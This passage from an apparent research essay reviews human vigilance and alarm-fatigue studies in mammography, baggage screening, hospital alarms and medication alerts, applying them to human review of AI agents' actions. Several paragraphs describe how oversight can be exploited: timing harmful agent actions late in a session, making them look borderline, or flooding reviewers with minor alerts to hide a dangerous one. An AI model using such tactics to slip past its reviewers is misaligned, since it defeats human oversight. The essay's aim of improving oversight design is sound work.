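The Norwegian study also has a weakness that the English trial avoided. The first three cases in a session contained far more cancers than later ones. Backmann and colleagues suspect that coworkers had alerted radiologists to suspicious images, which the radiologists then read first. They left those three cases out of their main analysis. But if the most obvious cancers were read first, the remaining ones would have been harder to spot, and the hit rate would have fallen even if the radiologists' performance had not changed. The Norwegian study did not reverse the order of cases to check for this.

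In tests cited by Backmann and colleagues, readers of other medical images also had fewer hits and fewer false alarms as they worked through 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of rapid breast MRI, found trends in the same directions, and overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. The study suggests that MRI may tire readers sooner because each scan contains more images. This is evidence against the idea that richer material will keep a reviewer alert.

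### How closely this resembles reviewing an agent

Approving an agent's actions is much more like reading mammograms than like watching Mackworth's clock. A mammogram reader is an expert looking for something rare in complicated material, and the images stay on the screen until the reader decides. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that having the images stay on the screen may be the main reason their results differ from those for radar operators. They also point to the readers' control over their pace and breaks, and to their motivation to reduce illness, which fits Hancock's view that experimenters create the decline by imposing a pointless task. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the readers had all these advantages at once.

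Reading mammograms may be less absorbing than it looks. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled and pressurised but "frequently intellectually nonchallenging". That phrase could fairly describe approving routine commands too. If the work is often unstimulating, the English result is more encouraging for agent review, because the readers maintained their performance without much to interest them.

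A more serious difference is in what reviewers are looking for. Breast cancer takes many forms, but those forms do not change from week to week. Readers see thousands of mammograms a year and take an annual test, and their centres review the cancers that screening missed. This practice and feedback teach them to see at a glance where to look. With agents, as in network defence, whether an action is dangerous may depend on its context, and the next agent may fail in a way the reviewer has never seen. A reviewer without a reliable first impression cannot safely shorten the search, so the same increase in speed could make them miss more problems.

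Double reading also limits the harm from one reader's errors. First readers in England found cancer in 0.74% of women, and the full process found it in 0.82%, so about one in ten of the detected cancers depended on someone other than the first reader. A person approving an agent's commands usually works alone. The incentives also differ, because recalling a woman does not delay the reader's next case, whereas a programmer who rejects a command may have to resolve the problem before continuing.

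Finally, a reader who starts to need more evidence before flagging a case misses borderline cases first, and in screening those cases are scattered through the session. Someone attacking an agent can make a harmful action look borderline and time it for late in the day, when the reviewer needs the most evidence to flag it. The average loss of hits in England or Norway would then underestimate the danger, because the attacker would choose the cases where the loss was greatest.

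The effect of breaks on screening may also be useful in overseeing AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues want enforced breaks to restore attention. In English screening, rested readers were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they were more willing to flag a case. That willingness leads to thousands of unnecessary hospital visits. If a false alarm in AI oversight causes only a minute's delay, a designer might want breaks because they make reviewers more willing to flag problems.

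## Airport baggage screening

Airport regulators already enforce breaks like those Mitchell and colleagues propose for people overseeing agents. In the European Union, a security officer may inspect X-ray images of baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then rest for 10 minutes or move to another job at the checkpoint. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this limit did not come from research on baggage screening. After consulting an airport security expert, Buser and colleagues believe it came from vigilance experiments, in which performance often falls after about 15 minutes. American screeners work for 30 minutes at a time. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the origin of that limit as unclear, although people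 often cite vigilance research to justify it.

These limits seem to rest on the same assumption that writers on AI make now, that findings from clock-watching experiments apply to a different kind of monitoring. Speed and colleagues doubt that they do. In the 42 studies that See and colleagues analysed, signals lasted between two milliseconds and a second and a half, so an observer who looked away could miss one and have no second chance to see it. The image of a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves the belt, and the screener can stop the belt or run it backwards. Screeners also have to decide about every bag.

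### Working past the limit

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by using software that adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of a few bags and records whether the screener reports it. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used these records to track screeners at one airport over sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' account of the study, time on the task alone made no difference, but when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Most of that loss came in the last ten minutes, which European rules forbid and American rules allow. Buser's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the loss at only two percentage points, which matches the first 20 minutes but not the full 30.

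Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested 71 professional screeners in an hour-long simulation. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, once with threats in one of every eight bags and once with threats in half. Detection did not decline over the hour in either group. Those who worked straight through reported more distress, but the breaks had no detectable effect on hits or false alarms.

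The simulation also exposed a problem with d′. By that measure, screeners were better at telling threats from harmless objects when threats were rarer, even though they spent less time on each image. Buser considers this implausible. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, but the impressions left by bags with threats seem to vary more than those left by harmless bags. An alternative measure allows for this:

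dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the harmful one. If s = 1, the formula gives d′. Buser and colleagues estimated s at 0.65, which gives the false alarm rate less weight than d′ does. The widths of the curves for harmful and harmless agent actions may also differ, so using d′ to compare reviewers at different prevalences could mislead.

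Missing a bomb in a simulation has no serious consequences, so Buser and colleagues ran a four-month field study at an international airport. They compared 22 screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes at a time with 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Both groups worked remotely from a room near the checkpoint, and together they examined 436,512 images.

Screeners working long sessions caught 85.5% of planted threats, almost the same as the 85.7% caught by those working short ones. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time when the load (the flow of images) was high, but showed no clear fall when it was low or average. A rough estimate from the published coefficients, for a typical screener around midday, is that hits fell from about 87% early in a session to 81% late in it when the load was one standard deviation above average. Here "early" and "late" mean one standard deviation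 below and above the average time on the task. At average load, hits fell from 87% to 85%, which could be due to chance. Only 15% of images came at a load at least one standard deviation above average.

Screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. On average, they said that continuing became hard after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes would be ideal. The study therefore supports Buser and colleagues' suggestion that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. But like the English mammography study, it provides little evidence about people who cannot stop. The differences between screeners were also much larger than the effects of time and load.

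Load is hard to interpret here because Buser and colleagues measured it as the number of images a screener had examined per minute since the session began. That number rises when there is a rush of passengers, but also when a screener works faster. Buser and colleagues may therefore have attributed to load some misses that came from screeners choosing to hurry.

### Speeding up to save effort

As the long sessions went on, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a hand search, whatever the load. Mammogram readers changed in the same way. In 2020, Joshua Rubinstein proposed an explanation called dynamic-allocation resource theory. In his account, people whose performance declines are conserving their mental resources, perhaps without realising it, rather than running out of them. They do this by working faster and changing how readily they report a target. A screener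 who cuts the search short reports fewer targets, so hits, false alarms and response times all fall. Saving effort matters more when there are more bags to get through, which would explain why hits fell only under high load.

Buser and colleagues think this theory fits their results better than competing theories. Boredom should have reduced hits the most when there were few bags to inspect, and screeners who had exhausted a limited resource should not have become faster. The theory also suggests why the mammogram readers' criterion rose during a session even though cancer had not become rarer.

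The evidence that screeners change how they work to save effort is still indirect. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms in the field, because many of the bags that screeners rejected did contain something forbidden, such as a bottle of water. In their earlier simulation, false alarms fell between the first 20 minutes and the second when one bag in eight contained a threat, but rose when half of them did. A wish to save effort cannot easily explain the rise. Buser and colleagues attribute the change to experience. The instructions had told screeners how common threats were, but they had to see this for themselves before they adjusted their criterion for flagging a bag. Expectations about how common threats are may therefore determine how readily screeners flag a bag, while the wish to save effort determines how fast they work.

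If the theory holds for permission prompts, reviewers should miss most when an agent sends many requests in quick succession.

### Missing what is rare

Making targets rare can lower the hit rate more than an hour of screening does. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only one display in 100 did, an increase psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on displays without one. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of bags, and misses rose from 20% when half of the bags contained a weapon to 46% when 2% did. False alarms fell at the same time, which suggests that people applied a stricter criterion for reporting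 a weapon.

These volunteers were not screeners, so *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 people who had just completed screener training in the United States. They too caught a larger share of threats when threats were common, and this advantage carried over into the next block, when threats were rare.

Whether a target is rare also depends on how narrowly it is defined. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They caught 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have found some of the rarest items harder to recognise, having seldom seen them. The University of Southampton's *visual search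 and the prevalence effect* describes how people who search for two things at once regularly find the common one at the expense of the rare one. Airport screeners, for example, see forbidden bottles far more often than explosives. Someone who often corrects an agent's small mistakes could likewise remain poor at noticing a kind of harm that almost never occurs.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, eye-tracking studies show that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, which supports Wolfe and Van Wert's model, in which searchers quit early. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that in some circumstances people also miss targets because they have formed a habit of pressing the "absent" key. Someone who has clicked "approve" hundreds of times could form the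 same kind of habit.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the displays, to report whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But people took longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, whereas rare targets made them answer faster, so mind wandering could explain many of the misses but not the faster answers. The experiment also relied on self-reports during a dull letter search, so its results may not apply well to screeners or programmers.

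### Making targets more frequent

If people miss threats because they are rare, showing them more threats might help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of the rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. Slower answers did not improve detection in this experiment, which is a reason to doubt that a forced delay before the "approve" button becomes active would make reviewers more careful.

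In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. For about half of the students, they scattered 50 more displays through the task, all containing a T, and gave feedback after each. This improved detection in the original 250 displays about as much as a single burst of frequent targets did for the other students.

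Because false alarms hardly changed, Becker and colleagues conclude that the students' sensitivity improved. But in every condition, students gave false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of displays without a target, and Klein and Feltmate warn against inferring a change in sensitivity from so few. A later eye-tracking experiment supports the conclusion better. Participants looked more often at shapes that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more items or become more willing to report a target.

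That explanation implies that planting one kind of threat may do little to help screeners find another. When people searched for both T and O, each letter became easier to find in proportion to how often it had appeared among the planted targets. Becker and colleagues also planted targets much more often than airports do. They added 50 targets to the 25 already there, raising overall prevalence from 10% to 25%, whereas airports plant threats in only 1% to 4% of bags.

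Results from other tasks are mixed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated surveillance video for two hours while counting hats. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two and 25% when there were 25. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, also having to spot planted signals narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

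Becker and colleagues also describe a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, but returned when they added a second question about whether that item really was a target. This suggests that when targets are rare, people can still find the most suspicious item but become too reluctant to call it a target.

### Threat image projection

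Threat image projection is software that adds fake threats to the X-rays of airport baggage. It draws on a library of X-ray images of weapons, bombs and other prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport that had about 1,000 such images for each of its two types of X-ray machine. For 2.9% of passengers' bags, the software placed one of these images at a random position in the bag's X-ray. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the X-ray again without it. If not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

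Planted threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback on a task that otherwise provides little. They also track each screener's performance over time. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. The scores therefore need to be reliable, so that they reflect more than luck, and valid, so that they indicate how well someone detects real threats.

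Buser and colleagues tested both with 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, with the rest coming from error. They estimated it by splitting each screener's planted images into two halves and correlating the hit rates. More images reduce the role of luck, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

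r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ is the reliability after multiplying the number of images by k. In the first six months, a screener needed to see 93 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 159 for 0.8 and 357 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They advise at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual.

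These numbers hold only if the planted threats are difficult enough. By the last six months, average hit rates had risen and screeners differed less from one another, so it took 189 images to reach 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Collecting enough data also takes time. At a planting rate of 2.9%, a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 planted threats. At the same rate, someone who reviewed 100 agent actions a day would need about seven working weeks to see that many.

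Planted threats can also look fake. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners at an international airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A screener who notices that an image looks pasted in can get credit for a hit without being able to recognise a real bomb. The scores also leave out false alarms, so they cannot separate sensitivity from criterion.

### Smugglers hired by the airport

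To find out whether the scores predict detection of real objects, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests, in which the airport recruited people to carry prohibited items through security. They report 1,194 tests of 474 screeners when describing the sample, but 1,184 tests of 468 screeners when describing the analysis. Their abstract gives 1,184 tests and 474 screeners. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

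Screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger analysis is the best evidence that hit rates on planted threats measure a real skill. But hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so an airport can use the scores to compare screeners but should not assume that someone who catches 90% of planted threats will catch 90% of real ones.

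How well the tester had hidden the item affected detection more than who was screening. The published coefficients imply that an average screener, at the model's reference checkpoint and machine, would detect a gun in 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of those of medium complexity and 35% of the most complex. The airport's quality control team reassessed the difficulty of each test after learning the result, so hindsight may have exaggerated these differences. Even so, the average hit rate of 79% is a poor guide to how often screeners would catch a smuggler who knows how to hide things.

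Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports a much worse result from a covert internal government test in 2015, in which American screeners failed to stop 95% of dangerous items. Real threats are rare at both European and American airports, so rarity alone probably does not explain why screeners missed 21% of items in one test and 95% in another. The testers may have used different items or hidden them better. Covert tests can also involve pat-downs and hand searches, so the American figure does not show how well people read X-ray images.

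Covert tests resemble an attempt by a human adversary more closely than planted images do, because someone chooses a real object and tries to conceal it. But the testers at the European airport followed a protocol when they chose and placed the items. A real smuggler could watch the checkpoint first, learn from other people's failures and choose the busiest time of day. Buser and colleagues did not include the screener's workload or time on the task in their analysis of the covert tests, so their results do not show how much a smuggler would gain by waiting for a rush.

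## Bedside monitor alarms

Unlike a baggage screener, who has to decide about every bag, a nurse can leave an alarm unanswered. Hospital monitors produce so many alarms that a nurse who answered each one would have little time for anything else. The important question for oversight is whether having so many alarms leads nurses to make poor choices about which ones to answer.

### False alarms and alarms that need no action

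A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes the settings in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit. The monitor averaged an infant's oxygen saturation over 10 seconds. If the average fell below 80% and stayed there for 10 seconds, the monitor sounded a critical alarm and sent it to the nurse's handheld device. A fall below 85% produced a less urgent "yellow" alarm. A hospital can reduce alarms by lowering the limit or lengthening the delay, but nurses will then learn of a real emergency later.

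An alarm can be needless because the measurement is wrong, for example when the patient has moved, or because a correctly measured problem, such as a dip in oxygen, soon corrects itself. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, distinguished these cases in a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition. They called a valid alarm actionable if it led to, or should have led to, treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

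| Unit | Alarms about the patient's condition | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General children's ward | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |

About 83% of the valid alarms in intensive care and 97% of those on the ward needed no action, so even perfect sensors would not have prevented them. Of the ward's 266 heart-rate alarms, 87% were valid and none needed action. Software that watches AI agents could have the same problem. Its reports that an agent has opened a file of passwords might always be correct, yet still waste people's time if the agent usually has a good reason to open it.

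Alarm counts are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Bonafide and colleagues recorded 5,070 alarms of all kinds in 210 hours, or about 24 an hour, but they looked for patients whose monitors alarmed often. Joshi and colleagues counted only critical alarms and recorded about 2.5 an hour for each infant. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, an average of one every 30 seconds in the two larger departments and one every two minutes in the rural one. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which intensive care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. It also cites estimates that 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms are false. Some of these estimates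 may include valid alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues avoid the word "false" because its meaning varies between studies.

### What nurses did when alarms sounded

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses responding to monitor alarms in the rooms of 40 children. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to 50% and 90% of the alarms.

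| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Ward nurses seem to have responded fairly promptly to some alarms and left others for an hour, which looks more like choosing between alarms than a general loss of attention. But only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care fell into the group with 80 or more, so a few children could have produced either pattern. The study was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

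Bonafide's group published a larger study in 2017, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time*. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on one unit of the same hospital. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time the researchers could adjust for several influences at once, and they found no association between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports the factors that did predict response time, with adjusted medians in minutes.

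| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has two or more | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child has complex medical needs | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| Child's earlier alarms needed intervention | 5.5 | They did not | 10.7 |
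| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Response times also rose by 15% an hour during a shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 minutes in the eighth, according to the paper's abstract. But nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*.

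This is the best evidence that nurses who let most alarms wait can still respond quickly to the important ones. But it is based on at most 50 alarms, and the classification may favour quick responses, because a nurse who arrives ten minutes later may find that the child has recovered and needs no treatment. In the 2015 study, the video reviewers also counted alarms that should have led to treatment, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

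Joshi and colleagues monitored ten infants for 2,369 hours. When the nurse was outside the room, someone entered within 90 seconds of only 26% of critical alarms. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted 6 seconds or less, so many ended before a nurse could have reached the room. Nurses also said they checked their handheld devices and other information, such as the infant's history, before deciding whether to go. The study's cameras could not record when a nurse had assessed an alarm from the corridor.

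The nurses' odds of responding within 90 seconds were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, but only 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. The odds rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses were less likely to respond to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips, and more likely to respond to infants with acute conditions such as blood infections.

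### Habituation, overload or triage

Nurses might respond slowly to alarms because they have become habituated to them, because they are overloaded, or because they judge that the patient is probably safe. A habituated nurse would respond more slowly the more alarms she had recently heard, even if she was free and even to important alarms. An overloaded nurse would be slow whenever she had too much other work, even after few alarms. A nurse who was triaging would let probably harmless alarms wait but respond quickly to those that seemed serious.

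The 2015 results fit all three explanations. Eighty needless alarms from one child's monitor may dull a nurse's attention, take up time that other patients need, and give the nurse good reason to expect that the next one will be needless too.

The 2017 results are more informative. After adjustment, the number of recent alarms no longer predicted response time, though it should have if those alarms had habituated the nurses. Nurses with one patient responded about three times as fast as those with more, which suggests overload, although their patients may also have been sicker. Nurses also responded quickly to lethal heart rhythms and to children who had needed help before, which suggests triage. Bonafide's group favoured this explanation and proposed that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to mean a life-threatening problem.

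The published figures for the Dutch infants imply that nurses outside the room responded within 90 seconds to about 28% of the alarms from an infant who had more than five an hour, but to only about 10% from an infant who had fewer than one an hour. They responded that quickly to 48% of the alarms from an infant with a blood infection, who had about 1.6 an hour. Ten infants are too few to establish a rule, but the number of alarms did not determine how often nurses responded quickly.

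In the Swedish emergency departments, more frequent alarms mainly delayed responses to low-severity ones. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. If the relationship that Johansson and colleagues estimated is linear, doubling the alarm rate in the two larger departments would add about one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. This result is consistent with overloaded staff still putting serious alarms first. The figures may miss some of the harm, because staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

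Nurses may still habituate to alarms over a longer period. Those with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer colleagues, either because years of alarms had dulled their attention or because they had learned which alarms could wait. All the nurses worked among constant alarms, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. Responses also slowed over a shift, which could be due to tiredness, as in a vigilance decrement, or to nurses knowing their patients better by the eighth hour. If knowing the patients explains the slowing, nurses should keep responding quickly to actionable alarms throughout the shift, but there were too few of those alarms to check.

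A hospital project described by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) reduced alarm notifications and sped up responses to simulated critical alarms. The result supports cutting needless alarms but doesn't show why it helps, because all three explanations predict faster responses. With fewer needless alarms, nurses would hear less noise, have more time, and have better reason to think that the next alarm was real.

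### Crying wolf in the laboratory and in air traffic control

Laboratory experiments support a simpler account, called the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop trusting a source that is often wrong. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues had people respond to alarms while busy with another task. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if half were real, they responded to about half. Most of the others responded to nearly all or nearly none.

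Matching works badly when the alarms all look alike. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the real emergencies. A nurse who responds to just as many, but knows which patients are unstable, could catch nearly all the emergencies. The response rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has a dangerous habit or is using good judgement.

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley showed in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) that false alarms can also affect what people do when no alarm is sounding. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that raised many false alarms harmed overall performance more than one that missed many failures. The false alarms made students less ready to act on the aid's alarms and less reliant on it when it was silent.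 People who rely less on a silent aid check more for failures themselves, which takes attention away from other work.

Wickens and colleagues then looked for the cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers, in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). The software alerts controllers when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. The researchers examined 495 alerts and judged 45% of them false, ranging from 28% to 58% depending on the control centre. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

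The controllers had a radar display and were already following the aircraft, so they could judge an alert without relying on its track record. This probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers were less inclined to follow alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise, which suggests that this protection weakens when people cannot easily check an alert themselves. The study is also weak evidence about very unreliable alarms, because more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with one actionable alarm in a hundred on the Philadelphia ward.

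### Which kind of agent oversight this resembles

To respond to an alarm, a nurse has to stop what they are doing and go to look at a patient, whereas someone answering a permission prompt makes a decision about something already on the screen. Fatigue therefore shows up in almost opposite ways, with nurses arriving late and reviewers approving too soon. The hospital studies measured whether and when nurses went to look, not how well they judged the patient once they arrived, so their response times cannot be converted into the share of bad commands a reviewer would catch.

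Bedside alarms are a better guide to a system in which software watches an agent and calls a person only when an action looks suspicious. That person is probably doing other work and has to decide whether to investigate each alert. The hospital evidence suggests that people will let many of these alerts wait, but may still respond quickly to serious ones if they can tell them apart. Alerts should therefore show how serious the problem is and include enough of the agent's recent activity for a quick check, as Dutch nurses checked an infant's readings before deciding whether to go. Any alert that the first person does not answer could also go to a second person. In simulated low-oxygen emergencies summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023), backup notifications and teamwork helped ensure that someone responded.

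Good triage depends on knowing the patient, and agents are harder to know in this way. Unlike an infant with chronic lung disease, whose harmless alarms are not meant to deceive, someone attacking an agent could trigger minor alerts until the person on call learned to ignore them, in order to hide a dangerous one.

Delay may also be more dangerous with agents. Many of the infants' alarms ended within seconds because the infant recovered, but a deleted database stays deleted unless someone restores it. A designer can make delay safer by pausing the agent until someone responds. The alert then becomes a permission prompt, which a busy person can approve without reading, much as a doctor can dismiss an on-screen drug alert.

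## Medication alerts and clinical reminders

Suppose a doctor orders verapamil, a heart drug, for a patient who already takes digoxin. The prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, finds a rule about combining these two drugs, and displays a warning. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Some systems ask for a reason when a doctor overrides an alert. In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), the most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

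The override may be right or wrong depending on what the doctor does next. Prescribing both drugs can be reasonable if the doctor then checks the patient's blood digoxin level, but Poly and colleagues point out that failing to check can cause serious harm. The software records the override the same way in both cases.

A drug alert of this kind is the closest hospital equivalent of a permission prompt. It interrupts someone in the middle of a task, requires a yes or no, and usually concerns a harmless order. But the software raises an alert only when an order breaks a rule. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) found that about one order in ten did so at a Seoul emergency department. Drug alerts are therefore more like the prompts of an agent that asks for approval only when a filter flags an action as suspicious.

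Unlike drug alerts, clinical reminders usually appear when a clinician opens a patient's record, and they recommend care that the patient is due, such as a vaccination. Dismissing one leaves that care undone rather than letting a possibly dangerous order go ahead, as dismissing a drug alert does.

### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of why clinicians dismiss so many alerts. One is overload, meaning that clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort through. The other is desensitisation, the paper's term for habituation. Hospitals should remove useless alerts if the cause is overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look might help if it is desensitisation.

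The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. They received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. That rate could hardly fall further, so the study's clearest results are about reminders.

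Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. The rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

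Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of overload, but other explanations are possible. The analysis compared clinicians with one another and did not track how each clinician's responses changed as alerts accumulated during a day. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because these clinicians' patients had more complex conditions.

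Repeats are hard to interpret too, because a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March may still have that reason in June. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode it 88% of the time when it came back. A larger share of repeats could therefore lower the average acceptance rate even if clinicians paid just as much attention to new reminders. About 26% of reminders were repeats. If clinicians had never accepted a repeat, raising that share to 31% would by itself have reduced overall acceptance by about 7%. They did accept some, so the larger share of repeats probably explains only part of the 10% difference.

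To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked soon after each reminder appeared and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

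Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that responses declined steadily among 178 physicians over 36 weeks. The physicians' software alerted them to patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. Responses fell from about 50% of alerts to 35%, and referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. Responses declined by 2.7% every two weeks. Ancker and colleagues give the figure as 2.7% a week, but a weekly decline of that size would have lowered the response rate to about 19% by the end.

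The trial randomly assigned which physicians would receive alerts. This analysis included only physicians who received them, so there was no comparison group to show whether repetition caused the decline. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives a total of 907 such alerts, or about five per physician in 36 weeks. That seems too few to produce the automatic dismissal that people usually mean by alert fatigue.

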